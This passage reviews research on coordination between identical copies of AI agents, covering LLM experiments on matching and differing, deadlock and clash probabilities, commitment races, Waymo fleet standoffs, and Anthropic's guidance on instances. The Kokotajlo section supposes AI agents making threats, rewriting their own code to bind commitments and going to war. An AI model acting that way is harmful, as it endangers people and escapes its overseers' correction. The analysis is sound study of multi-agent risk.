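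The models' written reasoning shows that they usually understood the task. When they had to differ, most looked for an obscure answer. This method works poorly for copies, because two instances that search for an unlikely city in the same way may choose the same one.

Ballestero and colleagues also tried a method that needs no insight into the other player. They told each model to list 100 valid answers and pick one at random, and the agreement rate fell from 27% to 12%. Two models choosing uniformly from identical lists would agree only 1% of the time, so the models didn't randomise well, but they did much better than without the instruction. Raising the temperature to its maximum had no statistically significant effect. A higher temperature weakens a model's preferences but doesn't remove them. If each of two instances has a 90% chance of naming Paris, both name it 81% of the time.

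Telling the models that the other player was an identical copy changed the average agreement rate by only about two percentage points in either task, which could have been chance. However, models that don't write out their reasoning before answering got significantly better at differing when told this.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, gave this information to every player. They tested thirteen models, each against another instance of itself, in one-round games with no messages. Eleven were small models with published weights, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Phi families. The other two, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, were larger models hosted by Google and OpenAI.

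Each instance saw the payoff table and replied with a probability for each of its two to ten actions. Sinishaw and colleagues calculated the average payoff from the two replies and turned it into a score:

- 0 is the payoff in the game's worst symmetric equilibrium;
- +1 is the best joint outcome in the table; and
- −1 is the worst joint outcome.

In the XOR game, the players want to choose different actions. They score +1 if they always differ and −1 if they always match. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player chooses by flipping a fair coin, which gives an average score of 0.

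Most of the small models beat the equilibrium in games that reward matching, but several did badly in games that reward differing. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5 in the latter. In the XOR game, a score that low would mean that the two copies chose the same action more than three times in four, which is worse than choosing at random. Size didn't explain the results. Gemma 3 12B didn't consistently beat Gemma 3 1B, which is about a twelfth of its size.

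The two hosted models were the exceptions. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the games that reward differing, and Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best possible outcome in five of the seven types of game. Their scores show that they did more than randomise well, because two instances that reply with the same probabilities in the XOR game differ at most half the time and so can't score above 0. To get close to +1, they must have submitted different probabilities.

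Something must have distinguished the instances of the hosted models from each other. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the small models' failures to the players having no index to break the tie. But they describe the instances as acting "as Players 1 and 2". If the prompts included those numbers, the hosted models may have used them as labels, with player 1 taking the first action and player 2 the second. An agent using UDT 1.1 would find this kind of solution. Running the games again without the numbers would show whether the models depended on them.

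The researchers also tested the small models in teams of four to six agents. Most did worse than the equilibrium, particularly with three actions to choose from. The researchers left out the hosted models because of the cost, so the study doesn't show whether those models' success extends to groups.

### A role name needs a rule

The experiments described so far required agents either to match or to differ, but Yuan and colleagues built a game that can require both. Two agents have ten steps to take eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table. A *competitive* target goes to an agent only if the other chooses something else, and a *cooperative* target requires both agents to choose it in the same step. The agents can't communicate, and they succeed only if they take all eight targets. Both agents were instances of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

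Yuan and colleagues first tried calling one agent the Leader and the other the Follower. At temperature 0, with ordinary instructions and competitive targets, the agents never completed an episode, with or without these names. The names distinguished the agents but didn't specify which ball each should take. Both agents went for the most obvious ball, collided, revised their choices in the same way and collided again.

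With the same two names, Leader and Follower, the agents completed all 150 competitive episodes at temperature 0 once they also had instructions for dividing the targets. Yuan and colleagues instructed each agent to work out whether the team should converge on a target or split up, put the targets in an order that any agent would arrive at, and take the part that belongs to its role. They call this method Theory of Scene. With the same instructions, agents named A0 and A1 completed 93% of the episodes. Agents with no names completed one of the 150, even though their instructions for dividing the work were just as good.

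In theory, that last figure should have been zero. The nameless agents also took at least one target in about a fifth of their steps, which exact copies with identical inputs could not do. Small variations in the computers' arithmetic are a likely cause, since they can change a model's output even at temperature 0.

### Predicting a copy

People often avoid collisions by predicting each other, and several methods for language models imitate this. The agent predicts which target its partner will take and then responds. When the partner is a copy and the targets are competitive, the method can defeat itself:

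1. The first agent expects its partner to take the red ball, because red is the obvious choice.
2. It therefore takes the blue ball, which is the next most obvious.
3. Its partner expects *it* to take the red ball, and also takes the blue.

In a mutual deference deadlock, each agent correctly predicts what its partner would do if the partner weren't making predictions. Both agents are then following the rule "do the opposite of the other agent", which has no consistent outcome for identical copies. Yuan and colleagues found that the agents' predictions were right only about 30% of the time when they had to split up, compared with more than 90% when they had to converge. Even when converging, an agent that made no predictions did better.

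The table gives success rates at a temperature of 0.7, each based on 150 episodes. The agents were named Leader and Follower throughout.

| Method | Competitive targets | Cooperative targets | Both kinds together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the most useful action (ReAct) | 41% | 97% | 57% |
| Take the option that stands out (Focal) | 47% | 42% | 50% |
| Reject arbitrary conventions (CFD) | 57% | 67% | 36% |
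| Predict the partner and respond (Classic ToM) | 73% | 87% | 54% |
| Infer the partner's intention (ProAgent) | 69% | 72% | 35% |
| Test hypotheses about the partner's strategy (HypMinds) | 66% | 62% | 47% |
| Derive a shared division (Theory of Scene) | 99% | 100% | 99% |

The second method uses a prompt from *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon and colleagues, 2026), a study based on Schelling's focal points. This prompt had the worst result on cooperative targets, where focal points should help. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to applying the same test of what stands out to every target, whether the agents need to meet or separate.

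Yuan and colleagues also prove a limit on what agents can do if nothing distinguishes them. Suppose both draw independently from the same probabilities over eight targets, *p*₁ to *p*₈. They collide with probability *p*₁² + … + *p*₈². This sum is smallest when all eight probabilities are equal, and it then comes to 1/8. Two such agents can therefore separate with a probability of at most 7/8 in one step, whatever the model, the prompt or the temperature. For the agents to finish in four steps, they have to separate with eight, six, four and two targets left, and the chance of this is at most

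7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27

But the agents have ten steps, which makes the limit much less severe. Under the game's rules, two agents that kept choosing uniformly at random from the remaining competitive targets would take all eight within ten steps about 98% of the time. That is far better than any of the first six methods and almost as good as Theory of Scene. As at the dinner table, models that reason about what to do are worse at separating than random choice would be. Random choice works poorly for cooperative targets, because two random choices from eight match only one time in eight. Theory of Scene's main advantage is that it handles both kinds of target with the same instructions.

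In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues showed one agent the list of targets in reverse order. The success rate of the simplest method, ReAct, rose from 41% to 95% on competitive targets. On cooperative targets it fell from 97% to zero, because each agent took the first item on its own list. Agents using Theory of Scene could sort the targets by name and still succeeded 93% of the time on cooperative targets.

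These results are useful to designers because they show that copies can follow a shared rule for dividing work. The researchers wrote that rule into the instructions, so the results don't show that copies would invent one. When the instructions left out the part about whether to converge or split up, success on mixed episodes fell from 99% to 18%.

### When agents reject arbitrary conventions

Some problems have no rule that stands out as correct. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) studied agents that have to cooperate without practising or agreeing on anything beforehand. In one of their nine games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn on a lamp that Bob can see, or leave it off. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall between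 them, which guarantees a total of 5.

The lamp codes "on means cat" and "on means dog" would work equally well, so the players face the same problem of tied mappings as Dai's copies. Removing the wall is the safe choice, but many models used the lamp and treated their code as the natural one. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, chose "on means cat", while GPT-5.2, as Bob, read "on" as dog with equal confidence.

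To test whether copies of a model find the same code natural, Hayler and colleagues told models that they were playing with an identical instance of themselves. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Otherwise it turned on the lamp whichever animal it saw, so Bob couldn't learn from the lamp which animal it was. The model relied on an understanding that it and its copy didn't share. Newer models aren't reliably better. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2.

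Hayler and colleagues also asked models to write complete programs for both players, and many of these programs broke ties by alphabetical order. Some paired the animal whose name came first with the lamp being on, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and paired that animal with off. Alphabetical order also fails to break ties consistently across languages, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

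As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues wrote a self-check for models to apply before acting, with instructions to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. One of its tests, for players in symmetrical positions, is "Is there a role assignment that could be flipped?" With the self-check, models consistently removed the wall. It also reduced the failure rate in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2.

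The wall game has a safe option that requires no convention, but the control game doesn't. If the engineers were in symmetrical positions, either assignment of who leads and who defers could be flipped, so an engineer who applied the self-check strictly would reject both of the outcomes worth 1. That would leave the clash and the deadlock, in which both engineers do the same thing. She would prefer the deadlock, so both would defer, and a precaution against one kind of failed coordination would have produced another. The self-check does require the model to judge whether a convention is arbitrary or essential, which leaves room for an exception, but it doesn't specify which convention to adopt once the model has decided that it needs one.

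Hayler and colleagues saw a milder form of this. In games where players could have built up a convention during play, models with the self-check kept choosing the safe option. The researchers accept this as better than relying on codes that the other player doesn't share. That is reasonable when the safe option has some value, as in the wall game, but a designer should check what agents get if they all choose it.

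Agents using the self-check completed 57% of the competitive episodes and wasted fewer steps on them than agents using any of the other five rival methods, which contradicts Yuan and colleagues' claim that agents using the self-check never commit to anything. They did worst in episodes that contained both kinds of target, succeeding in 36% of them. Replacing one of the agents with an instance of Gemma-4-26B raised the figure to 83%. Gemma is better at this task, but two instances of it succeeded only 61% of the time, so pairing different models seems to have helped as well.

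Another of Hayler and colleagues' games comes closer to mutual deference. Two agents start at opposite ends of a tunnel and have to swap ends, but only one can enter part of the tunnel at a time. The researchers based the game on a video of two driverless Waymo cars that met at a narrow passage and hesitated, each trying to let the other through. Yielding works well with human drivers, who usually then go, but it fails when the other car also yields.

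### Deference over judgement

The agents have nothing to disagree about in the games with forks, cities and coloured balls, or even in the tunnel. No agent has a better plan or knows something that would make it the right one to lead. Deferring in these games only means waiting or leaving an object for another agent. The reservoir engineers defer because each respects the other's judgement, and none of these experiments gives a model such a reason.

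The instructions also encourage the models to act rather than defer. They ask the models to eat, collect targets or earn a reward, so the usual failure is that several instances take the same thing. An agent told to leave a decision to any colleague who is at least as competent might behave very differently. The instances also start each game with almost the same context. Two instances that have spent a week on different parts of a project might have many differences they could use to divide roles, but they might also disagree about which of them knows more.

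In a simple, direct test, researchers could give two instances of a model different evidence about which of two plans is better, and tell each how reliable its own evidence is. Each would then choose to lead or defer without seeing the other's choice. If reliability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, they could compare the results with the payoffs calculated earlier for always deferring, tossing fair coins and using the best shared threshold.

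The researchers could then change one thing at a time. They could describe the partner as a copy, a stranger or a known expert, and add or remove an instruction to respect the partner's judgement. They should also tell some instances that the partner always defers. An instance that still defers is generally reluctant to lead. If an instance leads in that case but defers to its copy, the deadlock comes from how it reasons about the copy, and a designer would need to change that reasoning or give the two instances different labels.

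## Whether a shared procedure makes paralysis or conflict more likely

Two agents can fail to split their roles because each tends to lead too rarely or too often, or because their choices match too closely. Sharing a procedure makes their choices match, which helps when they need to choose the same thing and hurts when they need to take different roles but have nothing to break the symmetry between them. If the agents want different things, the effect depends on the payoffs and on what each knows about the other.

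### Correlation between two copies

Let each of two copies lead with probability *p*, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their choices. A correlation of 0 means that one copy's choice is no guide to the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always do the same thing. If the correlation is negative, they tend to do different things. By definition,

*ρ* = (P(both lead) − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

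Rearranging this gives the chance of each result:

- both lead with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*);
- both defer with probability (1 − *p*)² + *ρp*(1 − *p*);
- exactly one leads with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *ρ*).

For example, if *p* is 0.1 and *ρ* is 0.8, exactly one copy leads with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 3.6%. The copies deadlock 88.2% of the time and clash 8.2% of the time.

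| Chance that each leads | Correlation | Exactly one leads | Deadlock | Clash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0 | 18% | 81% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.6% | 88.2% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 18% | 1% | 81% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.6% | 8.2% | 88.2% |

Correlation makes failure more common, but which failure dominates depends on *p*, the probability that each agent goes ahead. The chance of a deadlock minus the chance of a clash is 1 − 2*p*, whatever the correlation. Copies of an agent that usually defers therefore mostly deadlock, while copies of one that usually goes ahead mostly clash.

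Correlation raises the probabilities of deadlock and clash by the same amount, which is a large relative increase in clashes when agents rarely lead. When *p* is 0.1, raising *ρ* from 0 to 0.8 makes clashes eight times as common, because when one copy leads, the other usually does too. For the reservoir engineers, who value a clash at −1 and a deadlock at 0, this lowers the average payoff from 0.17 to −0.046. They would do better never to lead, and this holds for every *p* once *ρ* is above 2/3.

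Copies can make correlated choices even when they randomize independently. Suppose half of all days look dangerous and half look calm, and an engineer leads with probability 0.9 on a dangerous day and 0.1 on a calm one. Two copies of this engineer see the same weather and randomize separately. Each leads on half of all days, but exactly one leads on only 18% of days, compared with 50% if their choices were unrelated. The correlation between their choices is 0.64, all of it because both copies respond to the same weather with the same procedure.

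A designer can estimate *ρ* by running two copies many times. If each copy leads in 30% of trials, independent choices would produce exactly one leader in 42% of them. If the designer finds exactly one leader in 21%, the shortfall is half the expected rate, so *ρ* is 0.5.

The same formula applies when a label successfully distinguishes the copies. Suppose the copies are randomly numbered 1 and 2, and number 1 leads. Before reading its number, each copy has a 1/2 probability of leading. Their choices are certain to differ, so *ρ* is −1, and the formula gives 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 2 = 1.

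In a matching problem, the copies succeed when they make the same choice, so each success rate is 100% minus the one in the table. With *p* at 0.1 and *ρ* at 0.8, two copies choosing between a station's east and west exits would meet 96.4% of the time.

### Different leanings instead of copies

An organisation can use agents that differ instead of relying on labels. Suppose a bold engineer leads nine times in ten and a cautious one leads one time in ten, each deciding independently. The bold one leads and the cautious one defers with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the reverse happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Exactly one of them therefore leads 82% of the time, and the remaining 18% is split evenly between clashes and deadlocks.

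Now their employer replaces both engineers with copies of the cautious one, who is better at reading gauges. Exactly one copy then leads only 18% of the time if their choices are independent, and 3.6% of the time if the correlation between their choices is 0.8. An employer who assessed the engineers one at a time would have expected an improvement, because each copy judges the water at least as well as the person it replaced.

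More generally, if two independent agents lead with probabilities *m* + *h* and *m* − *h*, exactly one leads with probability 2*m*(1 − *m*) + 2*h*². For a given average *m*, any difference between them raises this probability, whichever agent is more likely to lead.

In a matching problem, where the engineers have to choose the same option, this difference makes them less likely to succeed. The bold engineer and the cautious one agree only 18% of the time, while two cautious engineers choosing independently would agree 82% of the time.

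To benefit from a varied workforce, a manager has to pair bold people with cautious ones. If half the staff are bold and half are cautious, random pairing puts two people of the same kind in half of the pairs. Overall, exactly one person leads 50% of the time, which is no better than if each person flipped a fair coin to decide whether to lead.

| Pair | Success when roles must differ | Success when choices must match |
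| --- | --- | --- |
| Two copies, *p* = 0.1, *ρ* = 0.8 | 3.6% | 96.4% |
| Two independent cautious agents | 18% | 82% |
| One bold and one cautious agent | 82% | 18% |
| Two agents drawn at random from a mixed staff | 50% | 50% |
| Two copies with labels and a rule for using them | 100% | 100% |

The last row assumes that the copies can read their labels without error and can tell which kind of problem they face. Copies then do better than the bold and cautious pair at both kinds. Fixed leanings work as a rough label, but the agents can't ignore them when they need to match, whereas numbered copies can use their numbers for one task and ignore them for the next. Copies also automatically share the ordering that labels need.

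This is a reason to keep the shared procedure and add a label, at least where the designer controls both agents. Where nobody can guarantee the label, deliberately pairing agents that run different procedures is safer for a task that requires them to take different roles. It also gives some protection against a fault in the procedure, which two copies would share.

### When the agents want different things

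Two agents running the same procedure can still be opponents if each interprets the goal "I want to win" as being about itself. The usual model is the game of chicken. The payoffs below are invented, with the row driver's listed first, and *w* is the value of winning.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **This driver swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, *w* |
| **This driver goes straight** | *w*, −1 | −10, −10 |

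When *w* is 1, drivers who choose independently have a mixed equilibrium in which each goes straight one time in ten. They crash once in a hundred games and get an average payoff of −0.1. Two copies who know they will make the same choice can both swerve and get 0, so here the shared procedure prevents conflict.

Sharing a procedure prevents conflict only if the agents take the match into account when they choose. If each copy in a game of Chicken treats the other's swerving as a fixed fact, both go straight. Similarly, two engineers who reason causally and expect each other to defer will both lead.

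The outcome also depends on the payoffs. Let *w* be 3, perhaps because there is one place left on a ferry and the winner will catch it. If both drivers swerve they still get 0, but if exactly one goes straight they average 1. Besides their conflict, they now have the problem of splitting roles so that one goes straight and the other swerves. A public coin toss that sends the red car straight on heads and the blue car straight on tails would be worth 1 to each on average. Private dice barely help because a crash is so bad. With them, the copies do best if each goes straight one time in twelve, which averages 0.08.

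In general, copies lose by both swerving only when the average of the winner's and loser's payoffs is higher than the payoff from mutual swerving. Then they need a lottery or some other symmetry breaker, as the engineers do.

### Racing to commit

A driver can win at chicken by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, because the other driver then has to swerve or crash. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, ignoring how a situation came about, will race one another to make commitments like this, sometimes with disastrous results. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat when resisting would be worse. It also makes threats whenever it expects its victim to give in and not retaliate.

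When two such agents play chicken, the race develops as follows:

1. If one has committed to going straight and the other learns of it, the other does best by swerving.
2. Each therefore gains by committing before it has learned of any commitment by the other.
3. If each commits in ignorance of the other, they crash.

"Before" in step 2 refers to how much an agent has learned about the other when it commits, not to clock time. Exact copies with identical inputs learn everything at the same point in the procedure, so neither can win, and they either both commit or both hold back.

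The race to commit is a special concern for updateless agents. An agent that becomes updateless is in effect making many commitments at once, and Kokotajlo thinks agents have strong incentives to do this as early as possible, before they have thought through what they are committing to.

Copies have good reason not to commit first, because an agent that can follow the argument for doing so can also see that its copy will follow it. If one commits, both do, and each gets −10, so both should hold back. They can share the prize equally if it is divisible, and otherwise draw lots.

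A lottery also requires less trust than a promise that both will swerve. Once a coin has chosen the red car to go straight, the blue driver loses 1 by swerving and 10 by going straight, so self-interest is enough to make him swerve. If both drivers have promised to swerve, either would gain by going straight while the other swerved. So opponents who don't fully trust each other have a reason to toss the coin even when *w* is 1 and the two arrangements have the same average payoff.

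Kokotajlo anticipates the objection that capable agents would see the bad outcome coming. He answers that they may commit before they have thought that far. Everyone would be better off if everyone learned more before committing, but each agent gains by committing early, which discourages the reflection that would reveal the symmetry.

Recognising the symmetry also depends on how likely an agent thinks the other is to reason the same way. Let *w* be 1 again, and suppose an agent believes its opponent is one of two kinds. A *like mind* does whatever the agent does, and a *pushover* swerves whether or not the agent commits. Committing loses 10 against a like mind and gains 1 against a pushover, so it is the better choice if the probability of a like mind is below 1/11. Two copies with the same information make the same estimate. If both put the probability at one in twenty, both commit and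 they crash, because they have both underestimated how similar they are.

Kokotajlo's most concrete example involves agents that are not copies. Two artificial intelligences each think a little about game theory and then alter themselves to punish bullies severely. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other defines it as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and go to war. Both solutions are respectable definitions of a fair deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

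In an invented example of conflicting standards, two firms must agree how to share 100 hours on a machine, or neither can use it. The first could use all 100 hours, but the second has only 50 hours of work. The Nash solution gives them 50 hours each, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first firm 66.7 hours and the second 33.3. If each firm has committed to the standard that favours it, their demands add up to 116.7 hours and neither can use the machine. If each has committed to the standard that favours the other, they claim only 83.3 hours, and this mutual deference leaves 16.7 unused.

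Copies acting for the two firms would use the same standard of fairness, so they would avoid both paralysis and conflict as long as they agreed on how much work the second firm had. The two sides need to choose the same standard, and a shared procedure helps even opponents do that.

Another objection is that people seldom make devastating threats or fight costly wars over them, so artificial agents may not either. Kokotajlo replies that a program can bind itself by changing its own code, that others may find its commitments easier to believe, and that people do sometimes make such threats and fight such wars, especially when no authority governs them. He calls his claims strong but weakly held, and he is not certain that the problem is big.

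*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; "ASI" means artificial superintelligence) argued that an agent could resist the pressure of a commitment race by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author added a note reporting a potentially fatal flaw. The revised, narrower claim is that if both sides do race and their commitments overlap a little, this method might keep the overlap from escalating into a disaster.

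The symmetry argument is convincing for exact copies that know they are copies, because neither can expect to commit first. It is much less reassuring about agents that are only similar, or that have had different amounts of time to learn about each other. These agents may be alike enough to face the same pressure to commit, yet each may believe it is slightly ahead.

### Driverless cars of one fleet

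A driverless taxi company's fleet is a natural place to look for encounters between copies of the same controller. On 6 December 2025, three Waymo cars blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco and kept residents from leaving it. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) describes a video of two cars that appeared to have hit each other and a third, coming the other way, that appeared to have stopped when it sensed them.

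Waymo confirmed part of this in a statement quoted in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. The company said that two of its cars had made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn and that it was looking into the incident. Both cars were empty.

That account describes a collision, so the event was closer to a clash than to mutual deference, and the cars waited only afterwards. Each car may have been following a rule to stay put after a collision until help arrives. Such a rule would usually work with a human driver, who can back away, but two cars that both followed it would stay stuck. This is a guess about the software, so the standoff is weak evidence for mutual deference. Hayler and colleagues' description of two Waymos hesitating at a narrow passage fits mutual deference better, but it is based on a video rather than the company's explanation.

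Cars running the same procedure can also get in each other's way by choosing the same route, even when that route would be sensible for a single car. In 2021 The Robot Report, a robotics news site, covered complaints about a steady stream of Waymo cars making U-turns at the end of a street in San Francisco's Richmond District. One resident counted up to 50 on some days, and a local television crew filmed two trying to turn at the same time. Waymo denied that its cars were confused and attributed the turns to the city's Slow Streets programme, which limits through traffic on some roads.

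A common input caused a larger failure later in December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights. Some halted before the junction with their hazard lights flashing and others stopped in the middle of it, so other drivers had to steer round them. Waymo paused its service. The cars need not have deferred to one another, since a single car could have stopped at a dark light on empty streets. But the power cut put many cars in the same unusual situation at once, so the same weakness stranded several of them.

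### What one developer says about copies

Developers of language models have reason to consider this kind of repetition, because one model may be working in many conversations at once. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives it as one reason Claude should be slow to take drastic action on its own judgement. Because Claude operates at scale, its errors "can compound or be duplicated across conversations". Duplicated errors are correlated, though this passage concerns separate conversations and not two instances dividing one task.

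Anthropic also asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message, and to choose the best response to all of them. It describes Claude's decisions as "more like *policies* than individual choices". This is similar to choosing what a procedure will output everywhere it runs. But the exercise produces one response to one input, and the engineers need a policy that gives different responses to different inputs.

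The correlation also affects a safeguard that Anthropic hopes Claude will provide. People who tried to seize power illegitimately have historically needed many others to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop them. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of these "many hands". If ten soldiers each have an independent 30% chance of refusing an order, the chance that at least one refuses is 97%. For ten perfectly correlated instances of Claude, each with the same 30% chance, it is only 30%. A reliable disposition to refuse therefore matters more in copies than in a varied group of people, where some may refuse even if others comply.

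When one Claude instance directs others, the constitution breaks the symmetry between them. The others treat the directing instance's messages as instructions, while it treats their replies only as information. If the directing instance and a subordinate each wrote "you decide", only the directing instance's message would have authority, so the subordinate would decide. Anthropic also considers two instances negotiating for different people. Neither has authority over the other, and each should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests.
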